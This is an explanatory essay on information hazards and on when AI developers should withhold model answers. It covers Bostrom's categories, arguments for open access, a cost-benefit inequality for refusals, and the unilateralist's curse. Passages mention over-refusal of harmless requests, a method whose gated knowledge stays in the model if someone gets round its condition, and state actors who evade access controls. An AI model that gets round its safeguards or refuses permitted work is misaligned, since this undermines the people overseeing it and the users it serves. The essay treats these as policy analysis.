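# Information hazards and access restrictions on AI model outputs

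## What an information hazard is and what AI models add

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2011, and people mostly use the term for scientific and technical knowledge with dangerous applications, such as the genome of a deadly virus or the design of a bomb. Mainly editors, academics, journalists and governments used to decide whether to release such knowledge. Companies that run AI models now make these decisions too. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes replies to whatever its users type. Almost anyone can ask it about almost any subject, and the company that runs it has to decide which questions it will answer.

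Anyone in that position is a gatekeeper, a person, institution or system that decides what information passes to others. The job is hard because so much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that nobody can draw up a blacklist of biology that is good only for harm. Data on a virus that could cause a pandemic can help people develop countermeasures, but can also help anyone who wants to use disease as a weapon. An alarming result may even be useful because it raised the alarm. On their account, the right degree of secrecy depends partly on who is likely to use the information, since a hostile state may be able to exploit a fact that a terrorist lacks the means to act on.

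### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined the term as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information can also harm people, for instance by persuading them that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but Bostrom left it out, remarking that many of the ways it does so are obvious. Separating the two is also useful in practice, because greater accuracy reduces misinformation but can increase information hazards. For example, a developer who trains a model to make fewer mistakes about chemistry will probably increase the hazard on a few subjects.

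Information can be a hazard even if it never causes harm. Convergence Analysis' 2020 explainer, *What are information hazards?*, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which is an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, Convergence Analysis suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard", since otherwise all biological research would qualify as an information hazard. The label also depends on whose interests are considered. If police learn where a criminal is hiding, they may arrest him. That can be a good thing, but Bostrom allows that the information is a hazard from the criminal's point of view.

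Bostrom catalogued ways information can do harm, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not by itself a reason to withhold it.

### How true information does harm

Bostrom classified information hazards by how the information is transferred and by what effect it has. He listed six modes of transfer, beginning with the data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint. Lewis and colleagues recount that in 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published their findings but kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such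 details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that a bomb is possible also helps other developers, because they then know the effort can succeed.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. A person looking for a way to do harm has many options, and a hint about which ones experts fear shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed and used its own in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda later began a bioterror programme because of American worry about bioterrorism. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather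 dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI model's refusal to discuss a subject presumably carries a little of this risk, since the person asking can infer that the subject is worth pursuing.

The other three modes are easier to overlook. A template hazard comes from giving people something to imitate, as when a competitor sees how a firm organises itself and copies it. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. For example, able researchers avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, and the subject goes unstudied. An evocation hazard comes from the wording, because a vivid description can set off states of mind that a dry account of the same facts does not. Bostrom's example of a recovering alcoholic put at risk by a vivid account of a 1990 Pétrus illustrates this well,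 although he classes it as a temptation hazard.

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effects. For decisions about withholding information, the most important distinction is whether the harm requires an adversary. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens an adversary, such as a burglar who can steal money more easily because he knows where it is and when the owner will be home. Milder rivalries also count as adversarial, such as when a job applicant loses to someone who knew more.

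Many information hazards involve no opponent, and some harm only the person who learns the information. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so that he could watch a recorded football match in suspense, until the grandfather, who had seen it live, let the result slip. In a more serious case, a dying mother's son has been killed at war, and if the letter telling her arrives quickly, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. In other cases the harm spreads to bystanders. Sellers of used cars know more about them than buyers do, so wary buyers offer low prices, owners of good cars stay out of the market, and honest buyers and sellers miss out on trades. The physics research that preceded the atomic bomb is an example of such harm on the largest scale. Bostrom calls it a development hazard because the new capability is dangerous regardless of who is in conflict with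 whom.

The categories can overlap. Two doctors who declined to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife were later executed, so an adversary harmed them because of what they knew. The categories are still useful because the case for withholding information differs between them. If the danger comes from an adversary, a gatekeeper has to consider who else might obtain the information. If only the person asking is at risk, withholding it overrides that person's own judgement about what to know. Convergence Analysis notes that some people use "information hazard" only for harm to the knower, which excludes the most worrying cases. Bostrom's types describe how information causes harm but do not rank it by severity. Biologists and AI developers use tiered schemes for that.

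### From private data to dangerous knowledge

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) brought the term into the risk lists for language models. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas. One area was "Information Hazards", which they kept separate from "Misinformation Harms", as Bostrom had. It mostly covered private and sensitive data. A model might repeat personal details from its training text, correctly infer such details about someone, or give away a trade secret. The team classed only the leaking of private details as a problem already observed. The chatbot Lee Luda had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. They put help with weapons and cyberattacks under a different heading, "Malicious Uses".

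The emphasis then moved from leaks of private information towards knowledge that could be used to cause harm. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) still had "Information Hazards" as one of six risk areas. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) renamed the category "Information & Safety Harms" and defined it to cover "sensitive, private, or hazardous information". Its illustration of the category is still a leak of private images, but in its discussion of measurement, the information hazard to test for is a model's ability to output harmful biological information. In Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the examples are expert knowledge of medicine, chemistry, software and weapons.

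A model doesn't need strangers' bank details to be useful, so a developer loses little by removing them from the training text, even if finding them all is difficult. Removing chemistry would make the model less useful, because the knowledge that might help a poisoner also helps students and doctors.

### What a model can do with knowledge

The simplest thing a model can do is retrieve information. Search engines and libraries do this too, but a model can save the user much of the searching. Millière cites OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), which could supply accurate information on risky subjects that was public but hard to find. Retrieval removes some of the protection that came from such information being obscure, even though it creates no new information.

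A model can also explain what it retrieves to a novice, which Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, consider the main danger. They accept that the information exists elsewhere. But dangerous projects used to demand years of specialist education, which kept most people out, and they worry that a model can now take anyone through the material step by step. They write that this barrier "is now vanishing", but they say this to motivate a technical paper and did not measure it. The claim needs care because, as Lewis and colleagues note, a would-be attacker may also need money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a thing and rarely from reading about it. But they also point out that where potential attackers are numerous and unskilled, many could not reach even an easily rediscovered insight alone, and a step-by-step explanation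 would help those people most.

The name for that difference is uplift: how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with doing without it. It is easy to confuse with how alarming an answer looks. An answer full of technical terms may give an expert no uplift at all, and a plain one may give a beginner a good deal. (Marginal risk is the related idea for whole releases, the risk a release adds to what people can already find or do.)

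AI models may also combine scattered pieces of information into something hazardous. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. This suggests that reviewing documents one at a time may miss some hazards, because a model that has learned from ten harmless, properly published papers may still assemble something that none of them contains. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues described a version of this, in which future models work out a military strategy or a business secret by "triangulating data". They classed it as an anticipated risk that needed further analysis.

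Last, a model can discover something that nobody knew. In 2025, Millière treated this as a prospect for future systems. In autumn 2026 it happened repeatedly in a harmless field, the reading of old ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours, and he told the news agency AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026). According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), he gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and it transcribed the symbols and broke the code, tasks normally done by different specialists.

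AI's contribution here may be labour more than discovery. Church said that AI mostly brings persistence, and that historians leave many such ciphers alone because the older methods, though effective, take too long. The experience of Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, is harder to explain this way. He told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, including ciphers that people had long failed to solve, although some tough ones with less relevant data remained.

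The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops. In 1809 its plain text would have been an enemy hazard in Bostrom's sense, but in 2026 it is harmless. More dangerous information can stay secret in the same way this letter did. The coded text was in an online academic archive, open to readers, and only the difficulty of the cipher protected its contents. No editor or official could have decided whether to release the solution, because none of them had it.

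### Where knowledge can be held back

There are four points at which someone can restrict what a model makes available. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it directly. They can alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold what the model has learned, or refuse to let outsiders download them. They can withhold the model's answer to a user's request. Finally, if a user does get a result, the user or an editor can decide not to publish it.

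A model that withholds a hazardous answer still contains the knowledge behind it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps this knowledge in the model on purpose. The researchers trained a model to produce hazardous answers only when the operator's own software adds a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. They acknowledge that keeping the knowledge is a risk if someone gets round this condition. Rauba and colleagues object more generally that current safeguards leave the underlying capability in the weights, and they propose limiting how much of a model's internal computation is available for each request. Control over answers therefore depends on the developer continuing to run the model. Developers give up that control when they release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

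For models that companies run themselves, the point of answering is nevertheless the most important of the four. Removing dual-use material from the training data denies it to every user, including those with good reasons to ask. Restricting publication comes too late, since the person who asked already has the information and may never publish anything. Secrecy at that stage can also backfire, as Lewis and colleagues warn, because a public dispute over whether a result should have been published draws attention to it. When answering, a company can at least consider the particular question, and sometimes who is asking it.

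The two main ways to keep a model from giving out hazardous information are refusals and safety classifiers. In a refusal, the model itself declines to answer. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Models do not refuse reliably after their first round of training on text, so developers train them to do so later, largely by having people or other models rate sample replies. Millière describes the developers' goal as a model that refuses requests that could create a risk of harm, whether or not the user intends any. Some honest people will therefore go without an answer even when everything works as designed. A safety classifier is a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. With both methods, software makes a new decision for every question. Weidinger and colleagues observed that case-by-case ethical analysis helps researchers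 publish responsibly, but doubted that the same care would be possible for information that a language model reveals.

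## The ethics of open access to knowledge

Withholding an answer conflicts with several long-standing arguments for letting knowledge circulate. Some concern debate or the progress of science, while others concern readers who cannot pay or citizens whose government keeps secrets from them. These arguments therefore count to different degrees against a model's refusal to explain, for example, how to make a toxin.

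### Free discussion and shared findings

John Stuart Mill defended free discussion in 1859 on the grounds that people are fallible. He argued that they correct their errors through experience and argument, so they can rely on a belief only while others are free to attack it. Someone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false decides the question for everyone else, which Mill called assuming infallibility. Mill considered the objection that governments also act on fallible judgement when they levy taxes and go to war, but replied that acting on an opinion that has survived every challenge is very different from shielding it from challenge. One of his examples is Marcus Aurelius, a learned and gentle emperor who persecuted Christians because he believed they would break up society.

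Mill was writing about opinions, which may be wrong, whereas information hazards are true by definition, so his argument gives little support for publishing something like a toxin's genetic sequence. It does apply to the judgement that a subject is too dangerous to discuss, because Mill held that the usefulness of an opinion is as open to dispute as its truth. A developer that blocked all debate about which subjects are hazardous would have trouble finding out that it had restricted the wrong ones. Mill also opposed banning the sale of poisons, since people need them for innocent purposes, but he accepted that sellers might have to record who bought them and why.

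Scientists have a further reason to publish. *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), describes four norms that scientists treat as binding. One is "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Discoveries come from collaboration, so they belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Secrecy breaks this norm even when the motive is innocent. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who failed to communicate important discoveries. People admired him as a genius but thought him a little antisocial.

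Merton was reporting what scientists believe, and their disapproval of secrecy does not prove that secrecy is wrong. The reason behind the norm is that science advances when researchers can build on each other's results. That is a good reason to publish most findings, but a weak reason to publish a dangerous detail that other researchers do not need. Merton treats science as part of the public domain, but the duty he describes is owed mainly to other scientists. A discoverer could partly meet it by telling the colleagues who can use the result.

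In 2002 the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration* called for scholarly articles to be free on the public internet, for anyone to read, copy, distribute or pass to software for any lawful purpose. The signatories expected this to speed up research, improve education and let rich and poor share what they know with each other. They mainly wanted to remove charges for readers. They limited the demand to work that scholars give away without expecting payment, and they did not ask scholars to publish everything they find. An editor could therefore remove a hazardous method from an article, put the article online for free, and still comply in full.

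### Rights to information and to science

Article 19 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. In *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this as including a right of access to information held by public bodies and sometimes by other bodies that carry out public functions. An AI company would not normally fall into either category. States must also protect people from private parties who impair their freedom of expression, but only so far as the right can apply between private parties. A company's own refusal to answer is therefore unlikely to breach Article 19, but a government that ordered the refusal would have to justify it under the treaty.

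The right to science is set out in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reproduced in Utrecht University's *Article 27*. It gives everyone a right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits" and protects authors' interests in what they produce. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) counts scientific knowledge among the benefits, alongside products such as vaccines and fertilisers. The committee wants states to make the findings and data they fund accessible to the public. It accepts limits on applications of science to keep products safe, but says states must strictly justify any limit on the content of research.

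A language model does not fit easily into a scheme that separates the content of science from its applications, because it is an application that people also use to learn the content. Withdrawing a faulty medical chatbot would limit an application, but forbidding a model to explain published virology looks much closer to limiting content.

Some early drafters of the right to science were already considering the dangers of science. A text dated 31 December 1945, less than five months after Hiroshima, pairs a right to share in the benefits of science with a state duty to protect citizens from uses of discoveries that create "fear and unrest" (Schabas, 2023, *Codifying the human right to science*).

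### Whether models owe the public their answers

A newer argument applies only to AI. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia et al., 2025) points out that large models could not exist without their training data, which is mostly text, images and research that the public has produced over centuries. It adds that patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and that libraries exist to make knowledge available to everyone. It concludes that restricting a model's outputs privatises the benefits of public knowledge.

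The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. A historian who writes a book from a public library's holdings does not owe the public free copies, and the library still has everything she read. Copyright lets her charge for the book for decades, so the comparison with expiring copyrights supports eventual rather than immediate access. Much of the text freely readable online is also still under copyright, and paying its authors might satisfy their own claim better than giving everyone free answers.

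Crowcroft and colleagues could fairly reply that no historian absorbs the whole library or becomes the main way people consult it. This reply makes their argument strongest against a company that reserves its best answers for people who can pay, which is also what worries them most. They expect companies to ration AI as energy and network capacity run short, and fear that buyers of premium services will gain an advantage over everyone else.

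The argument is much weaker against a refusal on safety grounds. A company that withholds a dangerous detail from everyone, including its own customers, is not selling public knowledge back to the public. And if the public jointly owns knowledge, it can presumably decide jointly to withhold some of it. Crowcroft and colleagues limit the right they propose because unrestricted use today would consume resources that future generations will need. The safety of those generations could justify a similar limit.

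### What "open" means for papers, data, weights and answers

People who argue about openness often mean different things by the word. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) analysed 98 concepts of openness in the academic literature, ranging from open access to open surgery, and reported no clear consensus on what the word means in AI.

Open access to a paper means that anyone can read and reuse the text. The Budapest signatories and Merton support this directly, and so does Mill, since readers can correct only what they can see. Open access to a dataset lets others check the analysis and build on it. Merton's norm and the right to science both favour sharing data, but a dataset may contain personal records or the specific details that make up a data hazard. Scientists can publish a finding and withhold the data, as the discoverers of the supposed new botulinum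 toxin did with its sequence.

Open weights let people run a model privately and without depending on the company that developed it, while access through the company's servers does not guarantee either. People who have the weights still may not learn how the developer made the model. Paris and colleagues note that to study and modify a system freely, people need its documentation and training data as well as its code and weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires the code, the weights and information about the data. Critics objected that it does not require the data itself. Merton's norm supports releasing weights where scientists need them to check or extend each other's work. The right to receive information supports release less strongly, because a person can often get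 the same information by asking the model.

Answers are open when anyone can ask a question and get a full reply. The right to receive information and the argument about public knowledge apply most directly to this kind of openness. A company can provide this openness without releasing any weights. It can also stop doing so if an answer turns out to be dangerous, although it cannot take back the answers it has already given.

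### The case for limits

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation need not mean extinction, and includes any disaster at least as harmful as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a drop in global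 output of more than half lasting over ten years.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work that led towards it. In Bostrom's scenario, few colleagues would stop publishing unless Szilard explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, expelled students and staff would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly.

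Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if true, it gives only limited support to secrecy. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people can rediscover what one person hides. He looks instead to much more intrusive policing and stronger global governance, and says almost nothing about their drawbacks.

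One of his estimates also suggests that a partial restriction might achieve little in the worst case. Halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could might reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, since those who remained could be enough. Model refusals that stopped half of them would presumably do no better. Partial restrictions would do more against lesser dangers, where each person stopped means less harm. Delay can also help if it gives people time to develop a defence before the weapon arrives.

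The hypothesis more firmly supports caution about irreversible steps. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." A company that withholds an answer today can give it next year, but it cannot make a user forget an answer it has already given. Releasing weights is a larger irreversible step, because anyone may keep a copy. Yet withholding information can also do permanent harm. If secrecy delays a treatment, some patients will die before it arrives.

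In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued for limits on some research unrelated to weapons. He considered research into whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less able than others. Where many people already half believe this, he argued, they will overrate any evidence for it and the group will suffer, while evidence against it will do the group little good. Kitcher concluded that scientists should not pursue such research when its expected effect is to worsen the lives of people who are already badly off. But he opposed a legal ban, which could make the prejudice look like a suppressed truth. His argument depends on a prediction about how the public will misread results, so Mill's worry about who makes the prediction applies to it.

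*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation makes it harder to keep science open. Scientists voluntarily restricted recombinant DNA research at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and they argued over whether to publish the H5N1 bird flu experiments of 2011. Those cases involved a small number of experiments by identifiable people. AI systems that form hypotheses and run experiments with little supervision could produce hazardous findings much faster, and automated laboratories could supply the practical skill that untrained people lack. The paper concludes that "unconditional scientific transparency may no longer be viable" and proposes giving trusted institutions access to sensitive systems through monitored cloud services.

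This argument rests on plausible mechanisms, and the team did not measure how much faster hazards would appear. All of its members work at Google DeepMind, a large AI developer, so their preference for access through monitored services deserves some scrutiny. But the conclusion is modest, since it rejects only unconditional openness, which few of the arguments above would support.

### Concentrated power and slower defences

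The main argument against restricting access is that it concentrates power among those who still have access, while broad access may help people find countermeasures sooner. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an early statement of this argument in a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models. Tomašev and colleagues accept both points. They also warn that governments managing the risks of automated science may come to treat discoveries as strategic assets and keep them from other countries. A restriction that begins as a safety measure could then persist because it gives someone an advantage.

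Openness does not necessarily spread power evenly, however. Paris and colleagues observe that few organisations can afford to develop highly capable models, so publishing code and knowledge does not by itself distribute the capability. Releasing weights goes further, since others can then run a model that they could never have trained, but they still need hardware. (Whether openness also creates new gatekeepers is a separate question.)

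How much openness helps defenders depends on the field. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, its maintainers need to know about the flaw and may be able to fix it within days. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop, test and distribute, and an attacker would not have to wait. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the balance between attack and defence may not favour openness for biological risks. Telling selected defenders first is a compromise, but whoever selects them gains some of the power that worried Kapoor and colleagues.

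### A presumption of openness

Both sides can accept a presumption of openness that specific evidence of harm can override. Bostrom argues only that complete scientific openness is not always best, and the UN committees that defend access to information and science both allow restrictions. But the UN Human Rights Committee insists that restrictions remain the exception. A government that restricts expression must identify the precise threat, show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. Restrictions on online systems should generally target specific content, and the committee rules out generic bans on particular sites and systems.

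These duties bind states, but a company could adopt the same standard for its models. It would answer by default and would need evidence before withholding anything. A block on every question about viruses would fail this standard, but a block on one laboratory step might meet it if the company could show that the step would help an attacker and that no milder measure would be enough.

The remaining disagreement is about what should count as evidence. A direct and immediate connection between information and harm is easiest to show when that kind of harm has already happened. Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would come without such a precedent, so anyone who takes his hypothesis seriously will sometimes want to restrict information based on a forecast. Mill would reply that Marcus Aurelius also acted on a forecast when he persecuted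 Christians because he feared their religion would break society apart.

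## How to decide whether an answer should be withheld

Anyone who restricts information because they predict it will cause harm has to weigh that harm against what other people lose by not having the information. A simple way to do this is to estimate both in the same units and restrict the information only if doing so would prevent more harm than it causes.

### The decision as an inequality

In symbols, a developer should withhold an answer when:

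r × N_bad × Δ × H > f × N_good × b

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of ill-intentioned seekers whom the restriction stops | 0.5 |
| N_bad | Number of ill-intentioned seekers | 10 |
| Δ | Added chance of success that the answer gives each of them | 0.0001 |
| H | Harm if one of them succeeds | $1 billion |
| f | Share of legitimate users whom the model refuses | 0.1 |
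| N_good | Number of legitimate users who ask | 1,000,000 |
| b | What the answer is worth to each of them | $2 |

The left side is the expected harm that the restriction prevents, and the right side is the value that legitimate users lose. With the invented values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.0001 × $1bn = $500,000 and the right side is 0.1 × 1,000,000 × $2 = $200,000, so the developer should restrict. If people can easily get the answer elsewhere, the restriction might stop only a tenth of the ill-intentioned seekers. The left side would then fall to $100,000, and the developer should answer.

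In the original example, the developer refuses 100,000 honest people to stop five dangerous ones, nearly all of whom would have failed anyway. This is worthwhile only because H is so large. Refusing to answer a question about picking locks would prevent much less harm. Even if 1,000 burglars asked it, and the answer raised each one's chance of a $5,000 theft by one percentage point, stopping half of them would prevent only $25,000 of harm.

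Developers have published a little evidence about some of these terms. When the AI company Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. That average is a poor guide to f for a particular subject such as virology, since most sessions don't involve it and a virologist might trigger the safeguards constantly. Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

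If a change like that lowered f from 0.1 to 0.015 in the invented example and left r unchanged, the right side would fall to $30,000. The restriction would then be worthwhile even if it stopped only a tenth of the ill-intentioned seekers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should restrict a tiny, carefully defined part of biology and leave the rest open. This would keep f low while covering the questions where Δ and H are greatest.

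N_bad is harder to estimate. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that between December and August Anthropic found and disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, which scientists also run to prepare for pandemics. These five are only the suspicious cases that the company noticed, so the number of people who meant harm could be higher or lower. Anthropic also linked the cases to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls", which suggests that r is low for some of the most capable seekers.

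### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of answering is N_bad × Δ × H. To estimate it, a developer has to choose a baseline for what people can already find or do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares models with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. In a 2024 paper on open models, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked analysts to estimate the existing risk and the existing defences before attributing any danger to a model. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

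A developer can easily count the same alternative twice. If Δ is measured against the internet, a low Δ already reflects what people can find there, and lowering r because the information is online would understate what the restriction achieves. The developer should lower r only for sources missing from the baseline, such as a rival company's model that answers the question.

Legitimate users also lose less from a refusal when they can get the answer elsewhere. In the invented example, r fell by a factor of five because the answer was easy to get from another source. If legitimate users could get it there as easily as attackers, their losses would also fall by a factor of five, to $40,000, and the developer should still restrict the answer. "They can find it anyway" is therefore a good argument for answering only if attackers are better than legitimate users at finding it. That may often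 be true, because someone planning an attack has more reason to keep looking than someone who is just curious.

When several companies offer similar models, the marginal risk of any one company answering can be small because the others would answer anyway, even if a joint refusal would achieve a lot. With the invented numbers, a company refusing alone might stop a tenth of attackers, too few to justify the refusal, while all the companies refusing together might stop half, which would be enough. Marshall and colleagues propose that developers adopt a common minimum standard, so that people cannot collect hazardous information by exploiting differences between models' restrictions.

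### What the inequality leaves out

Estimates of Δ and H are so uncertain that single numbers can mislead. Suppose H is probably $1 billion but has a 1% chance of being $1 trillion, because an engineered disease might spread around the world. The average is then about $11 billion, and even with r at 0.1 the left side is about $1.1 million. The decision is therefore determined by an outcome that the developer considers only 1% likely.

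Ignoring that possibility would be reckless if the 1% is realistic. But a developer who can count any catastrophe they imagine can justify almost any restriction. One sensible precaution is to require a specific account of how the answer would contribute to the catastrophe before using the larger figure. Another is to calculate with a range of values and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the developer knows which estimate to improve.

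Defensive uses complicate the right side, because b counts only the value of an answer to the person who asked, and an answer may also protect other people. If one of the million users is a vaccine researcher whose answer is worth $5 million to the public, the average value rises from $2 to $7. The right side becomes $700,000, and the developer should now answer. Even that figure understates the loss, because a safeguard is much more likely to block a vaccine researcher than an average user. If it is certain to block her, her answer alone adds $5 million to the cost.

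A small exercise suggests that the defensive benefits can be large. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had paired six biologists with experts in using AI and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The pairs used Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed every specialist pair. The pairs had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate, and six pairs are too few to establish that the model made specialist knowledge unnecessary.

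The inequality also leaves out the fact that a developer can reverse a refusal but not an answer. If better evidence about Δ is due soon, this is an additional reason to restrict access until it arrives. The reason weakens as the wait grows longer, because legitimate users go without the answer in the meantime.

Finally, the inequality adds up everyone's gains and losses. Someone who believes people have a right to information would accept a restriction only if the left side were much larger than the right side.

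### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

A published finding reaches attackers and defenders at once, so its effect depends on which group can use it better. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe judged what attackers gain by asking whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could understand and apply it. For example, if criminals are already exploiting a software flaw, publishing it gives them little new information but warns everyone else.

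To judge what defenders gain, Shevlane and Dafoe considered how many more people would work on a solution once they knew of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult it would be to deliver to everyone who needs it. Disclosing a flaw in a web browser usually helps defenders, because the maker has engineers who can fix it and automatic updates that distribute the fix. A similar flaw in a medical implant might be as easy to correct in principle, but patients could remain exposed for years if installing the correction requires surgery. A new technique for deceiving people may have no fix.

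Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting the norms of computer security, where disclosure often favours defence. Their own argument also needs some adjustment for AI models, because a model's answer reaches only the person who asked. Publishing a flaw warns defenders that attackers may know about it, but defenders get no such warning when a model explains the flaw to an attacker. They benefit only if they ask the model too, and they may not know what to ask. An argument for publishing a flaw therefore doesn't automatically justify letting a model explain it to anyone.

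### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people or companies hold the same information, and any of them can release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that this makes a harmful release more likely than when one person or company decides alone, even if everyone means well.

Suppose that N scientists each know of a finding whose release would do more harm than good. Each independently decides whether to release it, with probability p of wrongly deciding to do so. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one releases the finding is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

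If each scientist independently has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful finding, the chance that at least one releases it is 40% for ten scientists and 92% for fifty. To keep that chance at 5%, each scientist's error rate would have to be about 0.5% in the group of ten and about 0.1% in the group of fifty. The scientist who releases the finding will tend to be the one who most overestimated its benefits, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

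Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give some weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. They might discuss the decision with the others, or ask themselves what the others would probably conclude. The three concede that history offers mixed support for this, since many advances began with mavericks who ignored what their contemporaries thought.

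The formula holds only if the scientists judge independently, and often they don't. If all ten rely on the same flawed risk assessment, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of release will stay closer to 5%. But their agreement is then weaker evidence that the assessment is sound, because they all trusted the same report. Rivalry can also raise p as more people hold the finding, since a scientist who expects a competitor to publish may decide that silence is pointless.

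The formula also assumes that everyone has the same p. If nine scientists each have a 1% chance of wrongly releasing the finding and the tenth has a 50% chance, the overall chance is about 54%, nearly all of it due to the tenth. AI companies are in a similar position when their models can answer the same question. A user who gets a refusal from one model can try the others, so the most permissive company largely determines what is available.

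The opposite error, withholding too much, arises when a release needs everyone's consent. If ten reviewers must all approve a beneficial paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks it is again 40%. The safeguards on a single model can work the same way. An answer gets through only if the model doesn't refuse and none of its safety classifiers blocks it, so each additional check makes it more likely that a harmless answer will be blocked. A developer can therefore refuse too much on its own model even while too much gets through across the market.

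People can also overcorrect for the unilateralist's curse and withhold too much. If every scientist assumes the others are cautious and defers to them, a useful finding may go unpublished even though most of them privately favour releasing it. They can avoid this by talking to each other before deciding.

### Laboratory evidence on uplift

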